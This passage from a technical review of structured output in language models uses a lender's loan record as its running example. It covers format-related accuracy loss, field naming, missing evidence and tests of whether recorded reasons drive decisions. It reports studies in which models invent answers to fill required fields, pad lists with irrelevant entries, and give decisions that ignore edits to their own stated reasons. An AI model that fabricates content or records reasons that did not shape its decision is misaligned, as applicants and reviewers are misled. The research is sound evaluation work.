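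### The format tax

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, set out to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. They define the format tax as

$$\text{format tax} = \text{accuracy in free text} - \text{accuracy in the required format}$$

Six open models and four closed ones were tested on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text, in a format that the prompt requested, and in the same format enforced by a token mask. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and they had a place for reasoning before the answer.

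Across the open models' 144 combinations of model, task, format and masking, accuracy fell significantly in 72 and rose significantly in 4. Most of the loss came from the prompt. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Masking raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy in free text was 61.5%.

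The losses may come partly from shorter reasoning. In 71% of cases, a model wrote less in the required format than in free text, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Models were most likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when the format made their output much shorter or much longer. If the same happens in loan decisions, a `reasons` field would leave out some of the model's reasoning and make that reasoning worse.

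Three newer closed models had almost no format tax without masking. Averaged over all tasks and formats, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points from the required format, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Masking caused no serious trouble for the three newer models in JSON, but in XML it lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics by 59 points. The model would fill the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

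A required format can also improve reasoning. On the logic puzzles, one open model tended to start its free-text answers with a table and fill it in before working through the clues. The JSON format made it reason first, and its accuracy rose.

Both ways of separating the reasoning from the format recovered most of the loss in the open models. Lee and colleagues made 72 comparisons for each:

| Arrangement | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
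|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls | 42 | 2 | +6.8 points |
| Hidden thinking | 43 | 11 | +9.2 points |

Two calls were safer, but they roughly doubled the number of tokens.

### Comparing masks under the same prompt

The no-harm theorem came with experiments that kept the prompt and the expected format the same. Nguyen and colleagues, the team behind In-Writing, used eleven open models, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers in the two-call method. They ran reasons-first JSON, two calls and In-Writing, each with and without a mask. These are some of the results on Last Letter, where the mask also required the answer to have exactly four letters:

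| Model | JSON, no mask | JSON, mask | In-Writing, no mask | In-Writing, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

The mask raised accuracy in every row. But the two older models still did much worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely. The gap was small for the newest and largest model, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better inside JSON.

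Much of the gain from masking came from strict scoring. Only 0.2% of Gemma's JSON answers on GSM8K parsed without a mask, and its score rose from zero to 86.7% with one. The scoring counted otherwise valid JSON as a failure if it was inside a code fence, although most developers would strip the fence.

The four-letter rule could correct an answer as well as its format. In one case, the model correctly listed the last letters as a, a, d and y, then wrote "aaday". When the mask allowed only four letters, it wrote "aady", the right answer. For the Llama model, this rule accounted for the whole rise from 53.6% to 71.0%. A rule on the reasoning was less reliable. Making the models start with "Let's think step by step" usually helped on mathematics, but it lowered one model's score on competition problems by 6.6 points.

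### Small models and long forms

Two other papers from 2026 argue that the losses come from limited capacity, since a model that can barely solve a problem has little capacity left for filling in a form.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models hard mathematics problems and a long schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step, a check of each step and the answer. The prompt described the schema, but no mask enforced it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 89.3% right in free text and 88.7% with the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Haiku scored 80.7% with a prose prompt that asked for the same information, so most of its loss came from the form.

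Haiku's main problem was length. It hit the 2,048-token limit in 49% of its answers, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy back to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and hardly improved with a higher one, so it must have had a different problem.

Shorter forms hurt scores much less. With a single reasoning field before the answer, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its 86.0% in free text in that test. But leaving out the reasoning field cut GPT-4o's score from 56.3% to 17.0%. These results give the lender a reason to keep the `reasons` field and to be wary of adding twenty more fields around it.

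Fan's results for Sonnet are not very secure. Two later runs with the long schema scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, since the other Sonnet scores stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7's score also dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, but that difference is too small to rule out chance.

*The Constraint Tax* studied much smaller models, most with under two billion parameters. On simple tasks where the schema had room only for an answer, a mask raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but cut accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. In another test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned requests into calendar entries. Its entries were always valid, with or without a mask, but the mask cut the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as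 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

The calendar result is odd because the mask should change nothing if the model already writes an entry that the mask allows and the software always takes the highest-scoring token. So either the mask blocked something in the original entries, or the two runs differed in some other way. The mask may have required a different field order or spacing, which a validator ignores. The lender should test for this by checking whether the mask accepts the model's own unmasked records character for character.

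### Where the disagreements come from

Many of these results conflict only because the researchers compared different things. The most important differences are in the prompts and in how the researchers scored answers that broke the format:

| Study | Were the prompts the same? | A right answer in a broken format |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | No | Usually counts, because a second model extracts it |
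| Kurt | Yes, in the rerun | Counts only if a text pattern finds it |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, when testing the mask | Counts |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Doesn't count |
| Fan | No, but one prose prompt asked for the same information | Counts if the last number is right |

Lee and colleagues found that masks slightly reduce accuracy, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that they increase it. Differences in scoring explain much of this disagreement. Repairing the JSON around a right answer raises a mask's score only if the broken version would have been marked wrong. Similarly, a lender gains from these repairs if its software rejects code fences, but not if the software can already fix them.

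The two papers agree on the larger effect, that reasoning inside a format is often worse than reasoning freely, and both attribute it mainly to the prompt's instructions.

Structured output appears to have no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5's score in Lee and colleagues' tests but to lower it by 36 points in Fan's. However, Lee and colleagues used a simple schema and allowed 8,192 tokens, while Fan used a long schema and allowed 2,048. Fan also found no loss with a short schema.

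The Llama model's scores on Last Letter differ even more. It got 77% in Kurt's rerun and 2% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, although both used a mask and JSON that put the reasons first. The most likely explanation is that Kurt's prompt included a worked example and theirs didn't.

In-Writing worked well with a single call, but Reddy and colleagues got a conflicting result that is harder to explain. A small reasoning model solved 63.2% of competition problems in free text, but only 51.2% when it thought freely and then wrote its answer under a mask. When a separate model turned its free-text answer into the record, the score was 62.6%. They conclude that even a mask on the final answer does harm. Another possibility is that the model normally keeps working after its hidden thinking ends, and the mask prevented it from doing so. In-Writing avoids this problem when it applies the mask only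 after the end-of-sequence token, because the model has already finished its visible answer.

### Two accounts of one decision

In the arrangements that recover accuracy, the model has usually reached its decision before the record begins. If $s$ is the text it writes first, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(s \mid x)\; P(r \mid x, s)\; P(d \mid x, s, r)$$

Suppose the free text ends with "I would deny this application." The decision is then almost certain before the model starts writing `reasons`. The record still has `reasons` above `decision`, so it looks the same as one from a model that reasoned in the fields. But `reasons` is now a summary written after the free text had already stated a decision. An intervention test that edits `reasons` but not the free text may leave the decision unchanged, even if the free text strongly influenced it.

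The two accounts can differ in several ways:

- The summary can leave things out. The free text might mention that the applicant lives in a poor area, while `reasons` lists only the debt ratio and the new job.
- The second call can misread the first. Tam and colleagues found that converting free text to a format occasionally introduced errors, which slightly lowered Llama's scores.
- The mask can change the answer. "Aaday" became "aady", which was an improvement, but a mask can also turn a different decision into a referral.

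With two calls, the lender can control what the second one reads. If the second call receives the free text but not the application, the record can depend on the application only through text that a reviewer can read. The postcode then can't affect the second call unless the free text mentions it or already reflects its influence. This doesn't make the free text faithful, because the postcode could still have influenced the first call.

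A lender that uses two calls or a switch should store the free text with the record because, unlike the entries in `reasons`, it could have shaped the decision. A copying rule like the one in Koo and colleagues' system could also force each entry in `reasons` to quote the free text word for word. The model could still choose which passages to quote, but it couldn't invent a reason when summarizing. But reviewers would have to read paragraphs again, which the record was supposed to spare them.

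### Hidden thinking

Hidden thinking creates the same gap between the two accounts, and the lender may not be able to store the first one. It also matters whether the mask covers the thinking. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open models, the mask applied only to the visible output, so each model could think freely. The required format hardly affected the thinking. For the same question, the thinking was similar in length with and without the format (the correlation was 0.72), and at most 3% of its sentences mentioned the format.

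This helps to explain why thinking protects accuracy, but it makes the record a less reliable guide to the reasoning. A model that thinks without regard to the form may not have checked the income, worked out the ratio and listed its concerns in the order of the fields, though a reader might assume it did. It may have considered the income only when it reached `income_verified`.

Before relying on a commercial service, the lender needs to find out whether the mask starts after the thinking, and whether the service returns the thinking in full, as a summary or not at all. A summary would be another account that might not match the others. If the service reports how many tokens the thinking used, the lender can run some applications with and without the schema and compare the counts. A sharp drop with the schema on would be a warning sign.

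Extended thinking doesn't always remove the format tax. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's score with Fan's long schema from 91.0% to 94.7%. That was still below the 96.2% the model scored in free text without extended thinking, though the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing an arrangement for the loan record

The lender should rule out putting the decision first, because the written reasons then can't have influenced the decision, which may also be less accurate. The best choice among the other options depends on whether the model loses accuracy when it reasons inside the record.

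The lender can compare reasons first with two calls by running a few hundred applications with known correct outcomes through both, using the same instructions and handling broken output the same way. A strong current model with a short schema may well be equally accurate with either. In that case reasons first is the better choice, with hidden thinking turned off if the service allows it, because the record then contains all the reasoning the model wrote down.

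If two calls turn out to be clearly more accurate, the lender should use them and treat the free text as part of the record, rather than accept worse decisions to keep the record tidier. An applicant who was wrongly denied gains little from a `reasons` field, even if its contents contributed to the mistake.

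## Choosing field names and allowed values

A schema affects both the shape of the record and what the model writes in each field. The field's name is already in the context when the model starts writing the value, so the name can work like an instruction. The allowed values matter most when the application lacks the evidence needed to fill in a field, because the model can mark the answer as undetermined only if the schema has a value for that.

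### The same form with a different field name

Changing a single field name can raise or lower a model's accuracy by several percentage points, as Le found in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026). Seven open models solved mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder Math500, while a mask constrained their output to a reasoning field and an answer field. Le named the reasoning field either `steps` or `Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps` and kept everything else the same.

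A model can meet the name in two places: in the copy of the schema in the prompt, and in the record, where the mask forces the model to write it. Le varied the two separately. These are the scores on GSM8K:

| Model | `steps` in both | Long name in record only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
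| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

Changing the field name only in the record helped five models and hurt two, and all seven changes were too large to attribute to chance. But in this test the prompt described a field called `steps` while the mask forced a different name. The mismatch probably caused Llama-3.2-3B's drop, because it lost 12 points with mismatched names and gained 8 when the prompt and the record both used the long name. A developer would normally use the same name in both, and in that case the long name beat `steps` for six of the seven models.

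On Math500, changing the field name in the record had a clear effect on only two models, and both got worse. When Le repeated the GSM8K test at a temperature of 0.8, the changes for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed about the same, but the DeepSeek model went from a gain of 6.4 points to a loss of 13.4.

Le also derived a condition under which a better name is sure to stay better under a mask. Let $R(k)$ be the model's expected score, between 0 and 1, when it writes freely after the field name $k$. Let $T(k)$ be the KL divergence that masking the value adds. Masking can then change the expected score by at most $\sqrt{T(k)/2}$, so a new name $k_1$ still beats the old name $k_0$ if

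$$R(k_1) - R(k_0) > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}T(k_1)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}T(k_0)}$$

This condition is hard to meet. Even if $T$ is only 0.02 for each name, the new name has to be worth more than 20 percentage points without a mask. Le didn't measure these quantities, and a name that fails the condition may still help.

Le tested small models on mathematics with one pair of names, so the numbers will probably differ for loan applications. The lender should still choose names carefully. If the model fills in `reasons_for_denial` before `decision`, the word "denial" is already in its context when it generates the decision, which may make "deny" more likely. The name `risk_factors` covers only facts that count against the applicant. A neutral name such as `findings` avoids both problems. The lender could also rename `debt_ratio` to `monthly_repayments_over_gross_income`, which would identify the ratio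 for both the model and the reader.

OpenAI and Google Cloud's *Structured output* both recommend clear field names and descriptions for the important fields. Google Cloud also advises against repeating the schema in the prompt, because this can lower quality.

Field names can also change the order in which the model fills in the record. Outside its Python library, Google Cloud generates fields alphabetically unless the developer sets an order with `propertyOrdering`. The order for the loan record would then be `debt_ratio`, `decision`, `income_verified`, `reasons`, so the model would decide before it checked the income or gave any reasons.

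### What models write when the evidence is missing

Google Cloud warns that if a field is required and the prompt doesn't contain the answer, the model will rely mainly on its training data. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models invent an answer in this situation by asking questions that had no true answer. Forty social media posts came with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of the replies, and the models had to describe the reaction. Twenty customer support tickets contained the line "call audio not transcribed", and the models had to report the customer's mood and complaints and give a quote. Any definite answer was invented, so a simple program could score the records.

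Each model answered in three formats:

- Prose, in two to four sentences.
- JSON with an escape value in every field: "insufficient_evidence" for fixed choices, and null for text and lists.
- JSON with required fields and no escape values. The model had to pick a sentiment from a fixed list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a quote.

For the posts, these are the shares of answers with invented content:

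| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented information in one of 40 prose answers and in all 40 answers with required fields. The 100% rate is partly a result of the test's design. The sentiment list had no truthful option, so every record that fitted the schema counted as an invention. The result shows that GPT-5.5 follows a schema even when no truthful answer fits it. When the schema included escape values, using JSON did not make the model invent more.

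In the support-ticket trials with required fields, GPT-5.5 picked a mood such as "frustrated" from a fixed list in all 20 trials and made up complaints in three. It never made up a quote, and wrote "no quote available" instead. Unlike a fixed list, a text field leaves room for a disclaimer like this.

The format explains much less of the other models' behavior. Eight of the nine open models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so they would have misled a reader even without a form. Among the open models, only Gemma 4 E4B invented reactions much more often in both JSON formats than in prose.

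Usman also tried telling models not to infer sentiment and to state plainly when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5 and three open models, though another open model, phi-4, switched to filling every field with null. This part had only ten trials per model, but the result is a good reason for the lender not to rely on a warning in the prompt.

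The study has other weaknesses. It has one author, most results rest on 40 trials, and the inputs are artificial. Another model graded the prose answers, and its grades matched a second judge's 93% of the time. Usman accessed the closed models through their makers' coding tools, which may add their own instructions.

Required fields seem to do little harm when the input contains the information needed to fill them in. Given the transcript of the call, all four closed models filled in every field correctly. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), emotional stories shifted eight models' approve-or-deny decisions by 0.8% in free text and 0.5% in JSON, and neither shift was distinguishable from zero.

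### Whether models use an escape value

Usman reran five open models with a mask that kept their answers within the form. Even when the mask allowed an escape value, none of the models used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quote in 203 trials. They used it 12 times in a field for how controversial the topic was. Usman concludes that the models noticed the option and declined to use it where it would have meant giving up an answer. Twelve records, nine of them from one model, are weak evidence for that. These five models had also invented a reaction in most of their prose answers, and a model that does that is unlikely to choose "insufficient_evidence".

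The closest study to a replication is more encouraging. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight newer open models to list items from each of 558 real documents, such as the requests in an email. The schema set a minimum number of items, often more than the document contained. When a model was asked for at least three requests from an email that contained only one, it returned the request, a remark about it, and "Thanks, Alan".

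| Condition | Too few items: lists longer than the true count | No items, minimum of one: lists with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum enforced by a mask | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

When a document had nothing to list, allowing "N/A" more than undid the effect of the enforced minimum. When a document had some items but fewer than the minimum, half the lists were still padded. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, barely used "N/A". The five models Usman tested with a mask were from an older generation, which may explain why they did so badly.

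Padding would be especially misleading in `reasons`. Suppose the lender requires at least two reasons, and the model has only one. It might add that the applicant rents a flat, which is true but had nothing to do with the decision. Most of the extra entries Barali and Paudel found were real text from the document, and almost half would have passed a check that the entry occurs in the source. The lender should therefore set no minimum for `reasons`.

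Sending the validation error back made the models pad their lists much more often. Among the lists that Qwen3.5-9B had left too short to pass validation, the share with more items than the true count rose from 10.0% to 69.0% after one retry. For Kimi K3, it rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. A line in the prompt saying that fewer items are fine stopped the extra padding on average, but the models then missed 24.3% of the real items, up from 17.0%.

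When Qwen3.5-9B was shown a minimum number of items, it padded 81–83% of its lists with hidden thinking on, compared with 43–47% with thinking off. In nearly nine out of ten of the padded answers with thinking on, the thinking included a statement that there weren't enough items, but a reader who saw only the record wouldn't know this.

Barali and Paudel didn't test any closed models. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, describes GPT-5.2 filling in an invoice form from empty input, but the people who reported it couldn't reproduce it through the API.

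Better evidence on closed models comes from Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *EviBench*. They asked ten models 3,182 questions about products in shopping livestreams, after removing some of the evidence or making it contradictory. The form had a field for declining to answer:

| Model | Declined when it should have | Declined when it could have answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 16.2% |
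| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 15.9% | 26.2% |

This agrees with Usman's finding that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus use an escape value and that many open models don't. It also shows that the closed models decline too often. An open model can learn to do better. After Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B on about 8,000 examples, it declined in 83.2% of the cases where it should have and in 13.4% of the cases where it shouldn't have.

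### Models that refuse by breaking the schema

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% with required fields because, in all 40 trials, it wrote a paragraph explaining why it couldn't fill in the form honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 broke the schema in 39 of 53 trials. On the support tickets, Haiku and Sonnet refused every time, while Opus returned valid JSON in its own format, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason.

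These refusals are honest, but the lender's software would register only a record that failed validation. If it retried automatically, it would repeat the request until the model complied or the retries ran out. A mask would make such refusals impossible. Usman didn't test the Claude models with one, so the study doesn't show what Haiku would write if it had to fill in the form. By turning on schema enforcement, the lender might lose a useful warning that the form doesn't allow an honest answer.

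Sonnet's results also show that a model's behavior on one task doesn't reliably predict its behavior on another. Sonnet invented the crowd's reaction in 90% of trials but never made up what a customer said.

The lender could make refusal part of the schema by letting the model write either a loan record or a short object like the one Opus produced. OpenAI doesn't allow that choice at the top level of a schema, so the choice would have to go inside a field. The model would also have to choose between the two objects before writing any findings. For most loan applications, "refer" works better because the model can choose it at the end.

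### Redesigning the loan record

In the original schema, `income_verified` is true or false. A "false" could mean that the payslips contradict the form, that there are no payslips, or that nobody could read them. The lender can replace it with this:

```json
"income_matches_payslips": {
  "type": "object",
  "description": "Use not_stated if there are no payslips, and unknown if there are payslips but they don't settle the question.",
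  "properties": {
    "passage": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "finding": { "enum": ["yes", "no", "not_stated", "unknown"] }
  },
  "required": ["passage", "finding"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The passage comes before the finding so that the model has the evidence in its context when it answers. If `debt_ratio` gets the same treatment, with a number or null as its value, an application without payslips might produce this record:

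```json
{
  "income_matches_payslips": { "passage": null, "finding": "not_stated" },
  "debt_ratio": { "passage": "Car loan: $310 a month", "value": null },
  "reasons": ["no payslips to confirm the income"],
  "decision": "refer"
}
```

A loan officer can now see what is missing and ask the applicant for it. But each of these changes can fail.

The model may ignore "unknown" and guess, as the weaker open models did, or use it too often. If it declined as often as GPT-5.5 did in EviBench, about one in six complete applications would go to a loan officer unnecessarily. The prompt also has to tell the model to use "unknown". *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instead instructs the model to fill a required field with a default when the information is missing. For a fixed list, the default can be the first allowed value, which is "approve" for `decision` in the loan schema.

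Software that processes the model's output can misread a null. If the lender's software reads a null debt ratio as zero, the applicant falls below the 36% limit and gets the loan. Making the field optional isn't a good substitute for null, because when the field is missing, a reader can't tell whether the model looked for a figure or skipped the question. In Google Cloud's sample weather forecast, three of the seven days have a null wind speed, and three have no humidity field.

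In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) keep null separate from a missing field when they score records. They also separate omission, where the model leaves out a value the document contains, from hallucination, where it supplies one the document doesn't contain. An unrelated test with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), scores a missing field the same as a null but gives credit for a correct null. The lender's own tests should give that credit too, because otherwise a model that guesses will look better than one that correctly returns null.

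Requiring a quoted passage can lead to padding, since the model has to quote something and some findings, such as the absence of payslips, have nothing to quote. *Prober.ai* (2026), a system that questions students about their essays, avoids this by requiring an excerpt field for each question but allowing it to be null. Even a genuine quotation may not support the finding. In EviBench, when evidence was both missing and contradictory, the open models scored 61% to 83% for citing the right sources but picked the right answer only 6% to 19% of the time.

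The model may also mix up "not_stated", "unknown" and "no". In EviBench, GPT-5.5 chose the right answer most often, 86.8% of the time, but it described the state of the evidence correctly only 38.5% of the time. The names of the states may partly explain this. "Missing" meant that some sources were absent but the rest were enough to answer the question, while "insufficient" meant that they weren't enough. More than half the questions were "missing", so a model that labeled all of those "supported" would get most of the states wrong while still answering well. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 76.6% of the states right, so the task was possible. For the loan record, a description of each value should help, and the lender could merge "not_stated" and "unknown" if the model can't tell them apart.

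The lender can easily check the new schema with Usman's method, by running a few hundred complete applications and a copy of each without the payslips. The model should return "not_stated" for the copies but not for the originals. Usman also suggests searching the schema, without a model, for every required field that has a fixed list of values and no escape value. In the loan schema, `decision` passes because it includes "refer". The original `income_verified` isn't technically a fixed list, but it has the same fault because the model can only write true or false.

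## Testing whether the recorded reasons drive the decision

Putting the reasons before the decision allows them to affect it but doesn't ensure that they do. The lender can test this by changing a field in a finished record, leaving the application unchanged, and asking the model for the decision again. If the new entry should change the decision but doesn't, the model was probably relying on something other than that field.

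### The intervention test

The lender needs to know in advance which decision each edit calls for. The lending policy leaves room for judgement at debt ratios between 36% and 45%, so changing a ratio from 0.41 to 0.39 doesn't imply any particular decision. The test works cleanly only where a fixed rule turns the fields into a decision. Suppose the lender tries it on a checklist of four true-or-false fields:

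- The income matches the payslips.
- Repayments are under 36% of income.
- The applicant has at least a year in the current job.
- The applicant has missed no payments in the past two years.

The prompt tells the model to approve if three or four are true, refer if two are true, and deny otherwise. The test then has five steps:

1. Have the model read an application, fill in the checklist and give a decision.
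2. Apply the rule to the model's checklist and see whether its decision matches. The checklist doesn't have to be accurate for this.
3. Change one field so that the rule implies a different decision.
4. Give the model the same application again, with the edited checklist as the start of its own answer, and let it write only the decision.
5. See whether the new decision matches what the rule implies for the edited checklist.

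Here are invented results for five applications:

| Application | Fields true | Rule implies | Model decides | Fields true after edit | Rule implies | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | approve | approve | 2 | refer | refer |
| B | 3 | approve | approve | 2 | refer | approve |
| C | 2 | refer | refer | 1 | deny | deny |
| D | 1 | deny | deny | 2 | refer | deny |
| E | 2 | refer | deny | 3 | approve | approve |

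Let $m_i$ be the model's checklist for application $i$, $y_i$ its decision and $C$ the rule. Stars mark the edited checklist and the new decision, and each bracket counts as 1 if its contents are true and 0 if not. The two main measures are

$$F_{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\,C(m_i) = y_i\,\big]$$

$$F_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\,C(m_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(m_i^{*}) = y_i^{*}\,\big]$$

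Before the edit, the model agrees with the rule on A, B, C and D, so $F_{\text{before}}$ is 0.8. It agrees both before and after the edit on only A and C, so $F_{\text{both}}$ is 0.4. The 40-point gap comes from B and D, where the records looked consistent but the decisions didn't respond to the edit, and a reviewer who read the original records could not have told B from A.

### The results for twelve models

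These measures come from Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, who ran the test on twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They chose four sets of problems in which a rule connects the intermediate fields to the answer:

| Benchmark | Task | Intermediate fields | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | 6–8 true-or-false rubric items | Flip an item |
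| AVeriTeC | Decide whether a claim is supported or refuted | Answers to 1–7 yes-or-no questions | Flip an answer |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | A formal query | Swap a column or an operator |
| CRUXEval | Predict the output of a short program | The value of each variable at each line | Change a value |

In one RiceChem case, Qwen3-8B marked seven of eight rubric items as true and gave the student a 7. The researchers changed one item to false, and the model gave a 6, as it should have.

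Many other cases went less well. Somov and colleagues put the average gap at about 18 to 23 points on three of the four benchmarks. Averaging their results for all twelve models gives slightly larger gaps on two of them:

| Benchmark | Agreement before | Agreement after | Agreement both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 24 points |
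| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24 points |

On TabFact, the models' answers matched their own queries only 29% of the time before any edit. An edit could therefore disrupt little agreement, so the small gap isn't a good sign. One small Llama model's answers never matched its queries, so its gap was zero.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest drop. On CRUXEval, it agreed with its own trace of the program 74% of the time before the edit, but only 16% of the time both before and after. On RiceChem, the figures were 83% and 70%.

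This is probably because a capable model can work out the output directly from the program, without the trace. It can't easily get a RiceChem grade without the rubric, because the grade is the number of true rubric items. AVeriTeC is more like CRUXEval, because models can judge its claims without a checklist. Eleven of the models also did this, and they were right 82% of the time on average, compared with 61% with the checklist.

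Loan applications are probably more like the fact-checks and the programs than the chemistry grades, since a strong model can judge an applicant directly from the bank statements. If so, upgrading to a better model could make the decisions more accurate but less dependent on the checklist.

### Correcting a mistake

The researchers edited the fields by introducing an error where the model had filled them in correctly and putting in the correct fields where it had made a mistake. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave a 6 to a chemistry answer that deserved a 2, and changed the grade to 2 when given the right rubric.

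Most models' decisions followed an edit more often when it introduced an error than when it corrected one. This is a problem for a lender, because a loan officer who sees that the model misread a payslip will correct the field and expect the decision to follow.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because corrections can be tested only on cases the model got wrong the first time. Those cases are probably harder, and a model that misread the application once may misread it again when asked for the decision.

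### Instructions, training and a tool

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make the models follow the edited fields. They first changed the prompt, and in the strongest version they told the model that someone might have altered the fields, that it should treat them as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", and that the fields overrode common sense.

They also trained two models on pairs of answers to edited problems, in which one answer followed the edit and the other stuck to the original decision. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer of each pair. These are the shares of cases in which Qwen3-8B agreed with the rule both times:

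| | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Strongest instructions | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Preference training | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The instructions had mixed effects on other models too. On AVeriTeC, they raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0.50 to 0.76 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.59 to 0.75, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the original claims fell from 72% to 58%. On RiceChem, they lowered the eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.27 to 0.17.

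A related experiment suggests why instructions are unreliable. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. Asking it to explain why each step was necessary raised the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps that were actually necessary for its answer barely rose, from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Preference training worked better overall, though the other model it was tried on, the eight-billion-parameter Llama, improved clearly only on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 92%. The share of its decisions that matched the record before the edit rose from 72% to 93%, but the share that matched both before and after the edit stayed at about 30%. A lender that checked only whether decisions matched the unedited records would wrongly conclude that training had solved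 the problem.

Training for one test may also not carry over to others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that improving a model's score on one measure of faithfulness didn't consistently improve its scores on related measures.

The biggest improvement came from a tool that applied the rule for the model. The model had to pass its fields to this function, and the function's result became the decision. For the loan checklist, the model would write something like `decide([true, false, true, true])`. The test then checks whether the model passes the edited fields or restores the original ones.

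With the tool, most gaps fell below 3 points. Two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on RiceChem because they had trouble writing the function call correctly. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain because the paper gives Qwen3-8B's gap without the tool as 63 points in one place and 41 in another.

*CASE* (2026) trains a model on examples with altered reasoning and misleading questions, then prevents it from using the question directly when it produces the answer. Information from the question can then reach the answer only through the reasoning. The lender could get a similar effect by asking for the decision in a separate call that includes the checklist but not the application.

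### Why a model might fail the test

A model may be right to ignore an edit. One of the paper's example programs adds 1 to 3 and doubles the result, so the trace contains a 4 and the output is 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, the model passes the test only if it answers 14, even though the program really returns 8. Similarly, a model given "repayments are under 36% of income" and a bank statement that plainly contradicts it might be right to rely on the bank statement.

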